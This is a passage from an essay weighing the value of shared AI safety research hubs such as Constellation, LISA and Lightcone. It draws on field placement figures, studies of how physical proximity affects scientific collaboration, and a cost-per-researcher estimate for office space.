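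A second center could also protect the field from shared mistakes. LISA's founders wanted to support many different research agendas so that the agendas wouldn't all fail together, and they promised to guard against groupthink. Their admissions process undermines these goals to some extent. LISA selects for "cultural fit", takes references from MATS mentors among others, and relies on an advisory board of leaders from its member organizations. Those leaders can recognize good research, but they may also prefer applicants who resemble them.

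### Desks, prices and the number of hubs

Permanent desks suit a hub meant for judging possible hires or building trust between people from rival companies, because both take months. Events are better for meeting people outside one's usual circle, since a campus can host several hundred new people in the time an office admits a handful of members. Lightcone wants both on one site and hopes to find its residents through the events. After more than a year of events it had six residents, so it had mostly built the events side.

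Charging works best for established organizations, which can compare a hub with other offices and leave if it isn't worth the money. It works less well for newcomers, because someone who has just finished a training program and has no salary can't pay much, yet may gain more from a desk than a senior researcher who is already well connected. FAR Labs and LISA both address this by letting people visit free and charging those who stay, and LISA lowers the price for people who can't afford it. Constellation goes furthest by paying its visiting fellows' costs.

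The argument for one large center is that possible connections grow faster than the number of people. A site with 250 people contains about 31,000 possible pairs, while two sites with 125 each contain half as many in total. According to Habryka, Lightcone considered other places but concluded that existing connections made anywhere but the Bay Area impossible. But nobody gets to know 249 colleagues well, so the connections lost by splitting a large site matter much less than the first few dozen each person makes. Having a separate London site means losing even less, because many of its researchers would never have come to Berkeley.

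The case for several hubs within Berkeley is different, since everyone could fit into one. Separate hubs give people who don't get into Constellation somewhere else to apply, and let operators find out whether dues or short stays work better. People at different hubs can still meet. Mox, a community space and incubator in San Francisco, offers two free visits a month to staff of partner organizations, including FAR.AI, Redwood and Lightcone.

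Having several hubs protects against a shared mistake only if different people decide what each hub does, but Coefficient Giving funds Constellation, LISA and FAR.AI. It does not fund Lightcone, which had less than a month of expenses in the bank in late 2025.

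## Evidence on research, hiring and coordination

Hubs publish more about jobs than about research or coordination, probably because jobs are easier to count. Constellation reports that over 80% of Astra's first cohort now work full-time in AI safety, for employers such as Redwood, METR, the large AI companies and the British and American government bodies that test AI models. It doesn't say how many fellows were in the cohort, so the percentage could mean ten people or fifty. Constellation gives more detail on the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB), a one-month course it ran with Redwood. MLAB had 75 participants, and over 20% of its graduates took full-time safety jobs, or at least 16 people if everyone finished.

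### Careers that might have happened anyway

Neither figure shows how many people would have ended up in AI safety without the program. Astra changed the careers of about one in ten fellows if 70% of them would have entered the field anyway, and six in ten if only 20% would have. MLAB's placement rate is about a quarter of Astra's, but its effect could be as large, since a course that admits less committed people has more room to change what they do.

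Other programs report that their alumni go into AI safety work at about the same rate as Astra's. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of hiring in the field, MATS says 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, and a rough tally across several other programs is also around 80%. Many such fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, so the rate probably depends more on who gets in than on anything particular to Constellation. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the shared space, though, because MATS has also run cohorts inside hubs.

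A fellow who gets a job isn't necessarily an additional person working on safety, either, because the employer would usually have hired someone else. The review finds that the field has plenty of junior researchers but too few senior ones to supervise them, so training one more junior researcher may mostly change which of them gets the job.

The review's author, a former Astra fellow, came from outside the community and can't imagine having become a field-builder without a similar opportunity. The author credits the move to the Bay Area, the connections, a good mentor and six months of full-time professional development. Constellation's site helps with the connections, but a mentor and a stipend don't require a shared space.

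In 2020 and 2023, Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, which funds work meant to bring more people into the field, surveyed people who were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Asya Bergal, a member of the team, describes the results in an essay for its newsletter, *Multiplier*. Respondents listed, without prompting, the four influences that had mattered most to their current careers. In 2023, 60% named at least one program or organization that the team was funding. University groups were the most common answer, named by 25% of the 329 respondents, followed by the career advice organization 80,000 Hours (20%) and effective altruism conferences (12%).

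The team didn't design the survey to isolate the effect of shared space, and the answers provide little evidence about it. Constellation doesn't appear in Bergal's table of common answers, which includes items with as few as five mentions. Nine people named Redwood, seven of them for MLAB or a similar bootcamp called REMIX. Fifteen named Lightcone, but twelve of those meant LessWrong, leaving about three for the offices and all its other work. This is only slight evidence against hubs, because Constellation was still fairly new in 2023 and an office can help people do better work without being the reason they entered the field.

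The 60% figure warrants more caution, because the survey was partly meant to evaluate the team's own grants. The team chose whom to ask, and the sample left out most people who had attended the same programs and then gone into something else. The team also funds many of the field's best-known recruitment and training programs, so a high share was likely if such programs matter at all. Some respondents presumably relied on the team's grants for their salaries, or hoped to.

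Bergal also collected career histories, and a few show how being in the right place might matter. Max Nadeau met someone at a retreat who offered Nadeau a teaching assistant's post at Redwood's bootcamp. Nadeau had expected to be in the Bay Area for three days and stayed six weeks. The post led to an internship, during which Nadeau got to know the grantmaker Ajeya Cotra, who offered Nadeau a job before graduation. But Bergal asked people who were already doing work Bergal considered important, so the collection leaves out people who spent time in Berkeley and didn't benefit from it.

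### Who ends up working together

Most of the direct evidence on research at Constellation is testimony. Martin Soto, a former Astra fellow who now works at the UK AI Security Institute, credits "endless conversations" with a mentor and with "everyone else at Constellation". Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*, a call for applicants, mentions research by past fellows on eliciting what models can do, and an independent evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi 2.5. The call doesn't say whether anyone outside the fellows' teams contributed.

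Researchers in other fields have been able to compare people who were placed together with similar people who weren't. In early 2012, 402 researchers from Harvard and its affiliated hospitals each attended one of three evening events, a requirement for applying for a set of medical imaging grants. Boudreau, Brady and colleagues, in *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, randomly assigned them to rooms of 28 to 43 people. For 90 minutes, the people in each room took turns standing by a poster of their own idea and walking around to see the other posters.

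Sharing a room raised the chance that any given pair would apply for a grant together from 0.16% to 0.28%, an increase of 75%. That amounts to 19 pairs, compared with about 11 at the rate for people in different rooms. Eight extra pairs is a small number to base a conclusion on. The paper gives an interval of 4% to 112% for the increase, but its simplest estimate is significant only at the 10% level, so the true effect could be close to zero.

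Afterwards every participant received a booklet with all the posters and everyone's contact details. If the effect is real, meeting in person did something that reading the same information didn't, which is a point in favor of a shared space over a good directory. Other details are less favorable to the case for hubs. The number of people in the room made no detectable difference, although the rooms were fairly similar in size. Reviewers scored applications from same-room pairs about the same as the rest. Each application needed at least two people, so the participants had an unusually strong reason to look for a partner.

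Of the 19 same-room pairs, 11 worked in the same clinical area, and Boudreau and colleagues found no effect on pairs who worked in different ones. *Engineering serendipity* (Lane, Ganguli and colleagues, 2020) followed the same scientists' publications for six years and found a different pattern, using data from badges that had recorded who interacted with whom. Interacting led to more joint papers among pairs with some interests in common, but to fewer among pairs from the same field, who may have seen each other as competitors. The estimated gain of 1.2 papers is hard to take literally as an average when only 0.06% of pairs of Harvard medical faculty publish together in a given year, so the direction of the effect is probably more reliable than its size.

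The removal of asbestos from the Jussieu campus in Paris is a closer match to a shared office than ninety minutes in a room. From 1997, labs there had to move in waves over 17 years, often at short notice and with little say in where they went, so many got new neighbors. Catalini (2018), in *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity*, matched the labs' locations to about 39,500 publications and compared pairs of labs before and after a move. In a typical year, 0.4% of pairs collaborated. Moving into the same building made a pair about 3.5 times as likely to do so.

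The extra collaborations took at least two years to show up. They came mostly from labs that had worked on different topics and cited different literature before the move, while labs that already worked on similar topics showed no clear gain. Joint papers by new neighbors were also more likely to be among the most cited. When a move separated two labs, they kept collaborating about as often as before. Clancy, who reviews innovation research in the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, reads this as evidence that being physically close matters a lot for starting a working relationship and much less for keeping one going.

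Proximity seems to have helped similar people in the Harvard grant applications and dissimilar people in the Paris papers, and the reason may be how much time they had. The Harvard applicants had 90 minutes to talk and four weeks until the deadline, so they could only start a project with someone whose work they already understood. Neighbors who share a building for years have time to learn what an unfamiliar lab's methods are good for.

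Catalini's results also include two warnings. During the moves, collaborations with other labs on campus fell as a share of the labs' total, because the labs lost more with distant labs than they gained with new neighbors. Catalini thinks the new neighbors may have been worse matches than those the labs would have chosen, which is a modest argument for curation. Labs in the same building also gradually came to cite more of the same literature, while the overlap shrank for separated labs. Neighbors may have been learning from each other, but people who worry about shared assumptions in Berkeley would expect the same pattern.

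Distance matters within a building too. *Proximate (Co-)Working* (Roche, Oettl and Catalini, 2023) studied 251 startups in a large American coworking hub that had assigned them their offices. It tracked how often a startup adopted a web technology that another startup in the building already used. Being within 20 meters of the other startup raised the probability of adoption by 3 to 3.5 percentage points, according to NBER's summary, *Startup Chemistry and the Coworking Environment*. Between 21 and 30 meters, the effect appeared only where startups had access to a common area. An earlier version of the paper, *(Co-)Working in Close Proximity* (2022), reports that the effect was greatest between startups that socialized but were dissimilar.

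Copying a web tool is much easier than taking up a research idea, so the 20-meter figure isn't a good basis for designing a research center. But if even a roughly similar pattern holds across Constellation's five floors, most people there have little effect on one another except at meals and seminars, and having a shared kitchen may matter more than how many people work in the building.

Lin, Frey and Wu (2023), in *Remote collaboration fuses fewer breakthrough ideas*, studied existing teams using 20 million research papers and 4 million patent applications. They used citations to score how disruptive each one was, from –1 to 1 (Scientific American, 2024). They found that remote teams produced fewer breakthroughs, and that people on these teams worked together mostly on late, technical tasks and less often on conceiving ideas and designing the research.

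The sample is very large, but the teams were not randomly assigned. Scientists may look for a distant partner only once the idea is settled and the project needs a particular technique, so the type of project could explain the distance rather than result from it. Catalini's data suggest that distance has some effect of its own. The separated Paris labs kept publishing together, but fewer of their joint papers were among the most cited.

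### What carries over to a curated hub

People in the Paris and Harvard studies met by chance, whereas Constellation selects people who care about the same problem, many of whom have read each other's papers before they arrive. In Paris, labs that already had this much in common gained little from becoming neighbors. A hub therefore probably helps newcomers most, along with pairs such as a security engineer and a governance researcher who would otherwise have no reason to meet. A hub that selects people for fit will have fewer such pairs.

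The two-year delay in Paris is a problem for a center whose fellows mostly stay three to six months. Some of the delay was the time needed to do and publish a study, and AI safety researchers often post results within months. Judging by the Paris labs, fellows can also keep up their relationships after they leave. But the Harvard researchers may have found extra partners in a single evening, which supports using events for introductions.

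All these studies also use data from 2020 or earlier, before a researcher could get useful criticism of a draft from an AI model. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026), a large field experiment on AI feedback to scientists, raises the possibility that such feedback will displace marginal human collaborations, but did not measure this. If that happens, quick opinions from nearby colleagues will lose value first, while news of unpublished work and a sense of who can be trusted should keep more of their value.

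### New organizations and unrecorded decisions

The public record on coordination consists mainly of organizations and programs that people started. Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean say they co-founded the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, after Astra. Larkin lists two programs that came out of the Generator Residency, M3 and the Longitude DC Intensive, but both are probably too new to have produced much. Results from the Incubator are harder to trace, and Constellation's Astra pages don't name any organization that its help for founders got started.

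New organizations are also weak evidence of coordination, and could add to the duplication that coordination is supposed to reduce. A count of plans that people changed because of what they learned at the site would be better evidence, but nobody has published one. Some of these changes would be hard to count, because a project that never started leaves no record, and the people who discussed it may have promised to keep the conversation private. The lack of data is therefore only weak evidence that coordination isn't happening.

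Constellation has at least planned to measure some of this. Its advertisement for someone to look after its community included the duty of building systems to track "network health", meaning participants' satisfaction, their engagement and the center's impact on them. Satisfaction and engagement would show that people like the place and use it. Impact is more relevant, but if the data come from asking participants, they will have the same weakness as the testimonials. Bergal, whose team funds Constellation, is making a forecast in writing of its "huge potential to be impactful" as a place to convene people.

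### What the space has to be worth

Even without a measured effect, we can estimate how large the effect would need to be for a shared office to justify its cost. Lightcone spent $70,000 a month on rent for its offices, $35,000 on food and drink and about $5,000 on contractors, according to *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*. Adding roughly $75,000 a year in staff time brings the total to about $1.4 million a year. Between 500 and 600 people used the offices at some point, but only about 100 had more or less permanent access, so the cost was around $14,000 a year per person with that access. If a researcher costs $200,000 a year and the work is worth what it costs, the office pays for itself if it raises the researcher's useful output by 7%.

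That threshold depends on the rent, attendance and what the space is compared with. Lightcone paid about 1.5 times the rent it needed to so that it could start quickly and have a flexible lease. At the lower rent, the required gain is under 6%. If only half the people with access came regularly, it is 14%. Most of them would also have needed a desk somewhere, so the fair comparison is with the cost of an ordinary office, which lowers the required gain.

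Seven percent is about three and a half weeks of work a year. One good objection over lunch could save that much by stopping someone from spending a month on an experiment that would never have worked. On these assumptions, a shared office looks like a reasonable bet even if its effects are much smaller than its users claim.

But this calculation assumes that the research is worth the $200,000 it costs. A funder who thinks a year of good safety research is worth $1 million needs a gain in output of only 1.4%. Someone with Habryka's doubts might see a 60% chance that the year's work does $200,000 of good and a 40% chance that it does the same amount of harm, for example by speeding up dangerous AI. Its expected value is then $40,000, and the office has to raise output by 35%. At even odds the expected value is zero, and no gain in output is enough. If harm is more likely than good, a more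 effective office does more damage. Better data on how much the users get done can't show which estimate is right.
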